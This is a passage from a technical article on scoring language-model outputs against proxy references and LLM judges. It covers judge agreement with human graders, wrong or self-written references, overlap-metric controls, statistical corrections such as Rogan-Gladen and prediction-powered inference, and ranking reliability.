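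| Reference in the prompt | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Written by a person | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

(The first column can exceed both of the others because a judge also gains agreement by approving more answers to easy questions than to hard ones.)

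On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its verdicts were hardly better than chance without a human reference but good with one. So GPT-4o could compare an answer with a correct solution even where it had failed to produce one itself. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported the same pattern earlier. The figures in the last column have margins of error of about 0.14 because GPT-4o answered only about 60 of the 200 questions wrongly. When Krumdick and colleagues reworded the grading prompt, those figures became 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67, so the contrast remained.

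The middle row is the relevant one for proxy references because its reference is an unchecked answer from a strong model. That reference raised κ by only 0.05 overall. In pairwise grading, using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference raised its κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest.

A weak judge with good references can therefore beat a strong one with doubtful references. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B had a κ of 0.63 with the human references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 with its own references. In pairwise grading, the two scored almost the same on another measure of agreement (0.85 and 0.86). That task was easier because each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, often from models of very different quality.

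### Correct references, whoever wrote them

Human references might help because they are correct or because of how people write. Krumdick and colleagues separated these two explanations by testing all five judges on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | κ with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
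| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Most of the benefit remains when a model writes the reference and a person confirms it. This should help anyone who can't afford to have references written, because reading a worked solution usually takes less time than producing one. Wrong references did far more harm than irrelevant ones, which the judges apparently ignored.

The remaining gap between 0.69 and 0.61 is within the margins of error, and part of it may come from the study's design. The annotators saw the human reference and were told to grade as if it were correct, so a judge given that reference was working from the same text as the people it was compared with. This does no harm if the reference is right, but human references also contain mistakes. One of the paper's sample solutions uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000,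 though the final ratio still rounds to 34.53%.

The same study also tested overlap metrics, using the correct human references and pairs in which exactly one answer was right. ROUGE had a κ of 0.26 and BLEU 0.15. If the right answer comes first half the time, this means ROUGE picked it in about 63% of pairs and BLEU in about 58%. The worst judge with the same references did better than every overlap metric, embedding model and reward model tested. Since the references were the same and had been checked, the difference must come from the scoring rule.

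### Grading with no reference at all

Leaving out the reference removes the risk that it is wrong, but the judge then has to work out whether an answer is right, and when it errs, it tends to grade too generously. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and where people had also graded the answers, the reversals generally brought the judge's verdicts closer to the human grades. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

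Ratings on a scale have the same weakness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which made it hard to distinguish a good response from a merely fluent one. They also changed when the same judge ran again.

Judges need the reference even more on technical subjects. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, as determined by comparison with values computed by a program rather than by human opinion. Removing the correct values from the prompt made far more difference than changing the judge, but including them did not guarantee good judgments. One judge that had them marked 32.5% of the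 answers correct, with a κ of 0.62 against the computed grades. Given the true accuracy, these figures imply that it accepted about one in six wrong answers.

When only 20.4% of answers are correct, a lenient judge distorts the score more than a strict one. Approving 17% of the wrong answers adds 13.5 percentage points to the score, while rejecting 7% of the right ones subtracts only 1.4.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

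When neither people nor a stronger model can supply a reference, the judge can write one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and chat. The judge first answers the question. A second prompt presents that answer as the reference and asks whether the candidate's final answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-4.

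Without such a reference, a judge's ability to answer a question was a surprisingly weak predictor of its ability to grade answers to it. Lin and colleagues measured the link with a partial correlation that controlled for whether the candidate's answer was right, and found it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. One reason was the judges' familiar tendency to be too generous. On average, they marked between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers as correct than actually were.

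Using the judge's own answer raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. That makes choosing a judge easier, because one can pick the model that answers best. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee good grading, because the judge now grades well where its own answer is right and badly where it is wrong. On the multiple-choice set MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step grading only for judges that could answer more than half the questions themselves, and Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ on other datasets.

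A simple model explains why some threshold should exist. Suppose the judge approves an answer exactly when it matches the judge's own answer, which is right on a share $g$ of questions. Suppose also that the judge's accuracy doesn't depend on which questions the candidate gets right. The judge then approves a share $g$ of the candidate's correct answers and wrongly rejects the rest. It approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Having the judge write its own reference therefore makes it too harsh instead of too generous, and at $g = 0.5$ it rejects half the correct answers. In practice, candidates and the judge tend to get the same easy questions right, so fewer correct answers are rejected, but those rejections fall mainly on candidates that can answer questions the judge can't.

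Lin and colleagues warn that errors can carry over in this way. Krumdick and colleagues found a related problem in which judges approve their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or its own answer served as the reference. A human reference reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* found no significant preference of this kind when references were present, so the size of the preference probably depends on the questions.

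### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge that followed Krumdick and colleagues' deliberately wrong references would reject nearly every answer, giving a κ of about 0. The actual κ was 0.21, so the judges still passed some correct answers. Usually they did so through carelessness, such as declaring that two texts agreed when they didn't. But in several cases GPT-4o recognised that the reference was wrong. When one reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an IRA (an American retirement account), GPT-4o listed the reference's errors and marked the candidate's correct explanation as correct.

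Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Judging Against the Reference*, using 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same kind from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, such as a different goalkeeper. For every question they also prepared two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement.

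The judge had to say whether the candidate answer agreed with the reference provided. With a swapped reference, the judge should therefore approve the false answer and reject the true one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that met this standard on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference, random-swap items | Random swap | Original reference, plausible-swap items | Plausible swap |
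|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Accuracy under a swapped reference is $(u + w)/2$, where $u$ is the share of matching false answers that the judge approves and $w$ is the share of true answers that it rejects. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by the facts would score 0, and one that rejected everything would score 50%, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's result. Lee and colleagues report that the most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference. Llama's 36.2% can't come from that failure alone. Even with $u = 0$, $w$ would be at most 72.4%, so Llama approved at least 27.6% of the true answers although the reference contradicted them.

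The drop in accuracy seems to come from what the judge learned in training. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge had given to the question, its accuracy was nearly the same as with the original reference. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It fell less on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model's knowledge is presumably less firm.

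Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, but helped slightly with plausible swaps. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to reject an absurd reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models grow, and it does across the sizes they compared within the Llama and Qwen families. But their table shows that GPT-5 loses at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and that the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B loses far less than the ordinary one. For a judge as capable as GPT-5, failing to follow short factual references looks like a minor problem. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and its successors could do better or worse.

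### Whether overruling is a fault

Following the reference is desirable only if the reference is correct. In the triangle example, a judge that rejects the reference's area of 0 and accepts 3 gives the mark a mathematician would give, but it is no longer applying the standard the researchers say they applied. Their score now depends on both the published references and the judge's own answers, and readers can't tell from the score which one decided each item. A different judge would mix the two differently.

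Whether the mixture is more accurate than the references alone depends on how good the references are. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of them is wrong. The judge overrules a share $s$ of the wrong ones, correctly, and a share $t$ of the right ones, mistakenly. The share of prompts graded by a wrong standard is then

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon(1 - s) + (1 - \varepsilon)\,t$$

With 10% of references wrong, $s = 0.5$ and $t = 0.02$, this falls from 10% to 6.8%. With 2% wrong and the same judge, it rises from 2% to about 3%, so letting the judge overrule references helps only when enough of them are wrong.

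These numbers also make the judge look better than it is, because $s$ is likely to be low for the errors that matter most. Lee and colleagues kept only swapped references that all 13 judges had identified as wrong. Real proxy references come from a language model, and Kim and colleagues found that strong models often make the same mistakes. A judge that shares the reference model's error has no basis for rejecting the reference. It should then follow the wrong reference closely, as it did in the experiment with its own wrong answers.

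In some tests, a reference that contradicts what the judge learned in training is right. The holder of an office may have changed since then, or a prompt may set a question inside an invented story. The judge would be wrong to overrule the reference in those cases. A fair compromise is to separate grading the answer from checking the reference. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to grade as if the reference were correct and to note any error in it separately. A judge model could follow the same instruction, and its notes would give the researchers a list of references to check first. The list would miss errors that the judge shares with the reference, so the researchers would still need to check a random sample.

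### Prompts with many good answers

A correct reference can still mislead a judge when it is only one of many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares this situation with one where the reference is the only acceptable answer. On 500 question-answer pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the reference's advantage arises because correct answers in this set repeat it, which makes them easy to approve.

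Across 310 summaries, the judge objected to slightly more error-free sentences when it had a reference. The increase was statistically significant under a strict way of counting objections (p = 0.047) but not under a generous one (p = 0.133), so it is suggestive at most. Doostmohammadi and colleagues similarly observed that GPT-4 marked good titles too harshly when it had a reference. A judge given the "poem about frogs" prompt with a single ChatGPT poem as the reference will probably have the same problem, because a poem can differ from the reference without being wrong.

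The judge's instructions can explain what the reference is for. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, two sound essays may share little wording. The benchmark gives three open-weight judges from different developers the case, the reference solution and the candidate's essay, and scores the essay by the median of their three marks. The median limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge, but does not protect against an error that two of them share.

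*GPBam* also has the judges grade three essays whose quality is known in advance: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. A full mark for the first shows only that the judge can recognise a copy. A high mark for the second would mean that the judge rewards legal style without checking whether the essay addresses the case. A respectable mark for the third would mean that the judge rewards familiar words, much as ROUGE-L does when a model copies its input.

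### A small model trained to compare

Running a large judge on every answer from every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller one. They started from EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter model that encodes text but doesn't generate it, and trained it on about a million examples, each with a question, a candidate's answer and a reference. The large judge described earlier supplied the labels. The trained model outputs the probability that the answer is correct, and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

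The table gives its accuracy against the large judge's labels, beside that of the program that searched for "Final answer:".

| Type of question | Program | Trained model | Trained model, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Answer found in a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

The small model matched general-purpose judges up to about 70 times its size. But the labels that define success are themselves a kind of proxy reference, and the small model learned from the same judge that wrote them. By the last section's rule, labels that are wrong on 2.5% of answers can reverse a true lead of at most five percentage points. The small model's lead over the program was larger than that on every type of question, ranging from 6.6 to 16.2 points. Against the better of two large judges, Qwen-3 14B and Gemma-3 12B, it was ahead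 on two of the 15 sets of questions (by 1.2 and 8.2 points), level on two and behind on 11, mostly by less than two points. Label errors could easily explain the small gaps.

The last column suggests that the model mostly compares two texts, since removing the question hardly matters except for answers drawn from a passage. Such a model presumably has little knowledge it could use to overrule a reference. This makes the score easier for the researcher to interpret, because it depends only on the published key. It also means that the triangle with an area of 0 would stay in the results until someone checked the reference.

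Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested mainly English questions with verifiable answers and left summaries, translations and open-ended instructions to future work. The method therefore doesn't yet replace ROUGE-L on the 80 Vicuna questions, but it is a good substitute on short factual answers, where the 0.3 threshold worked so badly.

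## Checks that show what a proxy score is worth

Even when a judge model accurately compares an answer with the reference, its score doesn't show whether the reference is right or whether the candidate got its answer from the prompt. An evaluator can test the metric, the candidate's understanding and the references separately. The checks that need only the references and the scoring program come first, because they take the least work and may show that the rest aren't worth running.

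### Scoring texts that should fail

Before comparing candidates, an evaluator can score four kinds of text that don't answer the prompt: a copy of the input, a random valid label, an answer to another prompt, and filler of the same length as the candidate's answer. The table shows three of these for the clinic prompt, along with a correct answer for comparison. The reference answer is "The clinic is open from 10 to 1 on Saturdays".

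| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The clinic's whole note, copied | 0.74 |
| "The library is open from 9 to 6 on Fridays" | 0.60 |
| "It was the end of a long day for everyone there" | 0.10 |
| "Saturday hours: ten in the morning until one in the afternoon" | 0.10 |

The copied note scores highest because it contains all ten reference words in order. The correct paraphrase scores the same as the filler. One prompt is weak evidence, but averages over a whole test set show how many points a candidate could earn in each of these ways. The random label applies only to tasks with fixed answers, and the floor it sets can be high. On the classification tasks in S-NI, it was right 42.6% of the time.

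To check how much of a candidate model's score depends on answering the right prompt, an evaluator can shuffle its answers so that each is scored against the reference for a different prompt. The candidate's own answers are the best ones to use because their style and length stay the same and only the connection with the prompt is lost. Suppose candidate A has a ROUGE-L of 24 and candidate B has 22, but their shuffled answers score 19 and 15. A leads by two points, even though answering the right prompt adds seven points to B's score and only five to A's. These gains aren't corrected scores, since the effects of style and content on ROUGE-L don't simply add up, but A's lead is no longer good evidence that A is better. The evaluator should shuffle answers only within one type of task. Otherwise a title may be scored against the reference for an essay, and the drop in score will mostly reflect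 the difference in format.

Scoring unrelated text helps separate the effect of answer length from the effect of style. When model A outscores model B, an evaluator can cut unrelated prose to the length of each model's answers and score it against the stronger model's answers. If the prose cut to A's length scores higher than the prose cut to B's, some of A's lead probably comes from length.

A candidate that beats all four controls has written something connected with its prompt, but it may still be false. None of the controls is a false statement made from the right words, such as "The drug is not safe for pregnant women". The evaluator can easily add one by changing a number or inserting a "not" in each reference. If these edited references score higher than correct paraphrases, the evaluator needs a different metric, and correcting the current metric's average score won't make it reliable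 on single answers.

### Changing the instruction

The next checks require new answers from the candidate. The simplest is to remove the instruction, as Kung and Peng did with Alpaca. We can conclude little if the score stays about the same. A large drop shows that the candidate was using the instruction, though perhaps only to learn the expected format.

Rewording the instruction should not change the content of the answer. To check this, the evaluator should compare the candidate's answers with one another as well as with the reference, since average scores can hide changes on individual prompts.

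Reversing the instruction is the most informative of these checks because the right answer has to change. The evaluator can ask for the weekday hours instead of the Saturday hours, or for the least likely cause instead of the most likely one. The altered prompt needs its own reference, and one written by the reference model could again contain an unchecked error. Edits with a known effect are safer. If the evaluator swaps the two sets of hours in the clinic's note, the correct answer to the original question becomes 9 to 5, and nobody has to write a new key.

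A candidate should get credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly, as in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. When the two versions are yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, a candidate that always writes "yes" gets half the questions right but never both in a pair. A candidate that guesses at random gets both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

ROUGE-L is a poor way to score answers to these pairs of original and edited prompts, since a wrong time can lower the score less than a harmless rewording. A program should check the detail that has to change, such as a time, a name or a label, or a person should read the answers. Passing shows only that the candidate model handles the edits in the test. Failing is somewhat ambiguous too, because a reversed instruction may be harder or stranger than the original. The evaluator should therefore confirm that people can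 answer both versions.

### Checking the references

To find out how many references are wrong, people have to grade a random sample of them. The graders need enough knowledge, time and access to sources to solve the problems themselves. They should record a verdict on each reference, because an average rating doesn't show how many are unusable. If they find 4 errors in 100 references, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 10%. If they find none, it could still be around 3%.

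The graders should also work without seeing a model's labels. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust a model's labels and stop examining them critically. A human check affected by this would mostly reproduce the model's errors while appearing to confirm its labels.

An evaluator who can't collect a large sample can repeat the scoring with references from another model family. If the ranking changes, it depended on the tendencies or mistakes of one reference model. Prompts where the two references contradict each other are good ones for a person to read first, because if the question has a single answer, at least one reference is wrong.

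Agreement between model families is much weaker evidence. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to questions on Reddit, three judge models from different families rated 10,000 items. Their Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.90 for relevancy and 0.85 for faithfulness. The judges were consistent with one another, but their ratings could still be wrong, since different models often make the same mistakes.

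Changing the model family also can't fix a test in which every candidate is better than the reference models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a test can reverse the candidates' ranking on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a reference model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Candidate A gets those 80 right and another 15, while candidate B gets the same 80 and another 5. On the 20 questions the reference model gets wrong, a candidate gains a mark for repeating the error and loses one for answering correctly. A therefore scores 85 and B scores 95, though their true scores are 95 and 85. The ranking reverses in this way for any set of candidates that get right everything the reference model gets right. The effect is weaker when questions have more than two possible answers.

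### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

The checks so far only reveal problems. If people also grade some of the candidate's answers, the evaluator can estimate what score people would have given the full set.

One method works for any proxy that marks each answer right or wrong, such as a judge model or a threshold on ROUGE-L. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it approves. Its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Human grades decide which answers are right. The proxy's approvals consist of right answers that it correctly approved and wrong answers that it let through, so

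$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 approves 80% of a candidate's answers, the share that are actually correct is 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. If the specificity is 0.50, the share is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. Two candidates with the same observed score can therefore differ by ten points in true accuracy if the judge approves one candidate's wrong answers more often. This may well happen with a fluent candidate trained on the reference model's output, so the evaluator has to measure both error rates separately for each candidate.

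The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Every sampling error in the observed score is divided by it, so at 0.45, a one-point error becomes more than two points in the corrected score.

### The prediction-powered estimate

The second method doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the proxy's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human grade and the proxy score on the answers that people checked:

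$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - s_j)$$

Here $s$ is the proxy score, $h$ is the human grade, $N$ is the number of answers with only a proxy score, and $n$ is the number in the human-checked subset. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. Suppose the mean proxy score is 0.80 on 5,000 answers. On 200 others, the mean proxy score is 0.79 and the mean human grade is 0.66. The proxy mean exceeds the human mean by 0.13 on the checked answers, so the estimated mean human grade is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67.

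The uncertainty has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - s)}{n}$$

The first is tiny with 5,000 answers. The second depends on how much the proxy's errors vary from answer to answer. If the proxy were always exactly 0.13 too high, it would add no uncertainty, because a few human grades would be enough to measure the error exactly. A proxy that only marks answers right or wrong can't be that consistent. Suppose that on the 200 checked answers it marked 30 wrong answers as right and 4 right answers as wrong, which fits the averages above. Its grades then differ from the human grades on 17% of answers, and the variance of the difference is $0.17 - 0.13^2$, or about 0.153. The standard error of the estimate is 0.028, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.73.

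The 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of 0.66, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.73. Adding 5,000 proxy scores therefore narrows the interval only slightly, about as much as adding 80 human grades would.

These figures also limit comparisons with a second candidate. If the second candidate's estimate has the same standard error and its errors are independent of the first's, the standard error of the difference is 0.04, and a lead of less than about eight points could easily be chance. Detecting a one-point lead would take roughly 64 times as many answers, both graded and ungraded. Using the same prompts for both candidates usually helps, because some prompts are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Still, a few hundred human grades are too few to confirm the leads of less than a point that distillation papers report.

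### Choosing between the two corrections

On the same 200 answers, the proxy has a sensitivity of 0.97 (128/132) and a specificity of 0.56 (38/68). The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives 0.68, close to the prediction-powered estimate, but its 95% interval, about 0.60 to 0.76, is wider than the interval from the human grades alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when the checked answers and the test answers differ in how often they are right.

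A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 overrates a candidate whose true rate is 0.77 by three points. An evaluator who measured the judge's errors on that candidate might subtract three points from other candidates' scores too. But the same judge gives a candidate whose true rate is 0.40 a score of 0.56, so subtracting three points leaves 0.53, which is still 13 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 0.40, but only because the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both candidates.

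Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it doesn't by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions with known answers. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen), with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.003) | Biology (true difference +0.048) |
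|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| Prediction-powered, separate and weighted | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly ahead of Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma look far behind, with apparent certainty. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula was 0.09 for Gemma, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered method correctly showed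 Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

The mathematics results are a better warning for ordinary use because the shared correction produced a false lead of nine points even though the difference between the judge's performance on the two candidates was small enough to be due to chance. Fiedler tested two judges and reports similar but less uniform patterns in other subjects, so the errors won't be this large on every test. Separate human grades for each candidate are still the safer default, and an evaluator who has them no longer has the main reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen.

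Few evaluations, even careful ones, meet this standard. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, checked its judge against human labels on 300 answers, 50 from each of six subsets. At least two people labelled each answer, and the judge was right on 92.67%. The paper also compared the judge with four others. However, all 300 answers came from results for one model, GPT-5.2, so they can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on weaker models.

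*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a second check of its judge, made after the researchers replaced one candidate model, Sonnet 5, with Sonnet 5.5. On one measure, the judge and the researchers had agreed on 98 of 105 answers in the main sample. They agreed on 18 of 21 in a new sample from Sonnet 5.5. Rechecking was the right decision, but 21 answers are too few to tell whether the judge was less accurate on the new model's answers.

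Agreement can also vary with the kind of prompt. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models comply with norms of research integrity when users frame their requests in five ways. For its audit, three people labelled 200 responses for each framing. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between the people and the judges. A purely random sample might have contained too few covert requests to reveal this. An evaluator who samples equally from groups of unequal size must weight each group by its share of the test before correcting the overall score.

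A high percentage of agreement can hide a judge's failure to catch wrong answers. Suppose people and a judge both approve 91 of 100 answers and both reject one, while each approves four that the other rejects. They agree on 92%, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.16, because two graders who each approved 95% at random would agree nearly as often. The judge caught only one of the five answers that people rejected, which readers can see if the report prints all four counts.

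### How much human grading a proxy can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any such correction can reduce the need for human grades. The basic prediction-powered estimate can be worse than human grades alone if the proxy is poor, so they considered a version that gives the proxy a smaller weight when its scores track the human grades less closely. They proved that no other unbiased estimate does better in their setting. Even with unlimited proxy scores, it makes each human grade worth at most

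$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

grades, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy score and human grade on single answers. In the example with 200 checked answers, $\rho^2$ is 0.38, so the factor is 1.6.

Their main result is that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, so the correction at best halves the number of human grades needed. "No more accurate" here means that the judge's verdicts match the truth on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the candidate gets right.

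Suppose the candidate is right on 90 of 100 answers, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. The most useful judge with that accuracy rejects all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are errors, and people have to grade the answers to find out which half. The factor here is 1.8. A judge that approved every answer would be just as accurate but useless, so a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful.

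The proof assumes that grades and verdicts are simply right or wrong, that the human-checked subset is a random sample, and that the estimate is correct on average. It also treats the judge as a black box, with no information about which prompts mislead it. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit for the prediction-powered estimate to judges that give probabilities, under a similar condition on accuracy. If a judge makes half as many errors as the candidate, the limit rises from two to four.

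Their experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, apply directly to proxy references because models were scored against a strong model's answers instead of the real answer key. With right-or-wrong scores, the factor was often well below two, and it stayed below two even in some cases where the answers came from a model better than the candidate. The exception was when the strongest models of the time supplied the answers for scoring the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the theorem depends only on relative accuracy, so it applies equally to a 2026 candidate that is as good as its judge.

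Overlap scores probably save fewer human grades. A correlation of 0.3 with human grades gives a factor of 1.1, or a saving of about 9%. According to Dorner and colleagues, Arun Chaganty and colleagues proposed essentially the same correction for automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE in 2018 and found a gain of around 10%. If an evaluator has an overlap metric and a budget for 200 human grades, the corrected score therefore comes mostly from the human grades, and the metric improves it only slightly.

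The limit doesn't apply where grading is much easier than answering. Comparing an answer with a correct reference is often easier than writing a correct answer, which is a good reason for people to check the references first. Correcting a reference improves the grading of every candidate on that prompt, including later ones, while grading by hand corrects the score of only one candidate.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement that the estimate be right on average in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the candidate's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and confine the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human-checked subset. This stops a handful of unusual grades from producing an absurd correction, but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with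 simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human grades. A 30% reduction is useful, but it is equivalent to having about 43% more human grades, so most of the human grading is still needed.

### Close rankings

A proxy can also pass a check on systems that are far apart but fail on the systems researchers want to compare. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) examined this for AlpacaEval in *The Progress Illusion*. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a candidate's answers to 805 prompts with answers by an earlier version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the candidate wins, so a candidate scores well by beating the reference answers rather than by matching them.

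Xu and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those from Chatbot Arena's human votes, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with AlpacaEval scores less than two points apart, a typical improvement in recent papers. For the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length, Kendall's τ was 0.869 over all pairs and 0.196 over the close ones. If there are no ties, 0.196 means that about 60% of the close pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

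Some of that drop is unavoidable, because models with nearly equal scores are often nearly equal in quality, and the human ranking is least certain for them. A τ of 0.196 therefore doesn't prove that the judge is wrong about the other 40% of pairs. But with a τ this low, a two-point gain on AlpacaEval is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

The choice of opponent also affects the ranking. If the reference model beats two weak candidates on nearly every prompt, both win rates are close to zero and the test can hardly distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this in human votes when they ranked models only on their contests with a single opponent. Depending on the opponent, τ with the full human ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, and it was lowest with the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses. Part of the disagreement must arise because these rankings rest on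 far fewer votes than the full one.

Using several opponents does not reliably improve the ranking of close models. WildBench, a similar test, averages over three reference models, and its τ for pairs less than two points apart was 0.455, higher than with any one of the three. But that figure comes from fewer than 15 pairs, and three opponents require three times as many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues mixed opponents in AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons, the ranking of close models did not consistently improve.

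An evaluator can run the same check on ROUGE-L by collecting pairs of systems whose scores differ by about as much as the improvement in question, then counting how often people prefer the higher-scoring system. The result supports only claims about ranking systems. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which metrics ranked the systems perfectly, but the metrics' correlation with human labels on individual answers ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

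### What a paper should report

Official guidance is still taking shape. The US standards institute requested comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Fiedler's checklist is more specific, and covers the corrections and their uncertainty. For a score against proxy references, a paper should report:

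- the exact reference model, its prompt and settings, and the reference texts themselves;
- the scoring program and its settings, or the judge model and its full prompt;
- the scores of the copied input, random label, shuffled answers and filler, beside those of the candidates;
- how often each candidate was right on both the original and the altered version of a prompt;
- how many references people checked, how they chose them, who the graders were and how many references were wrong;
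- the ranking with references from a second model family;
- for each candidate, the four counts of agreement and disagreement between proxy and human grades, and the corrected score with its interval;
- for each claimed improvement, the interval for the difference, and how often the metric agrees with people about systems that close.
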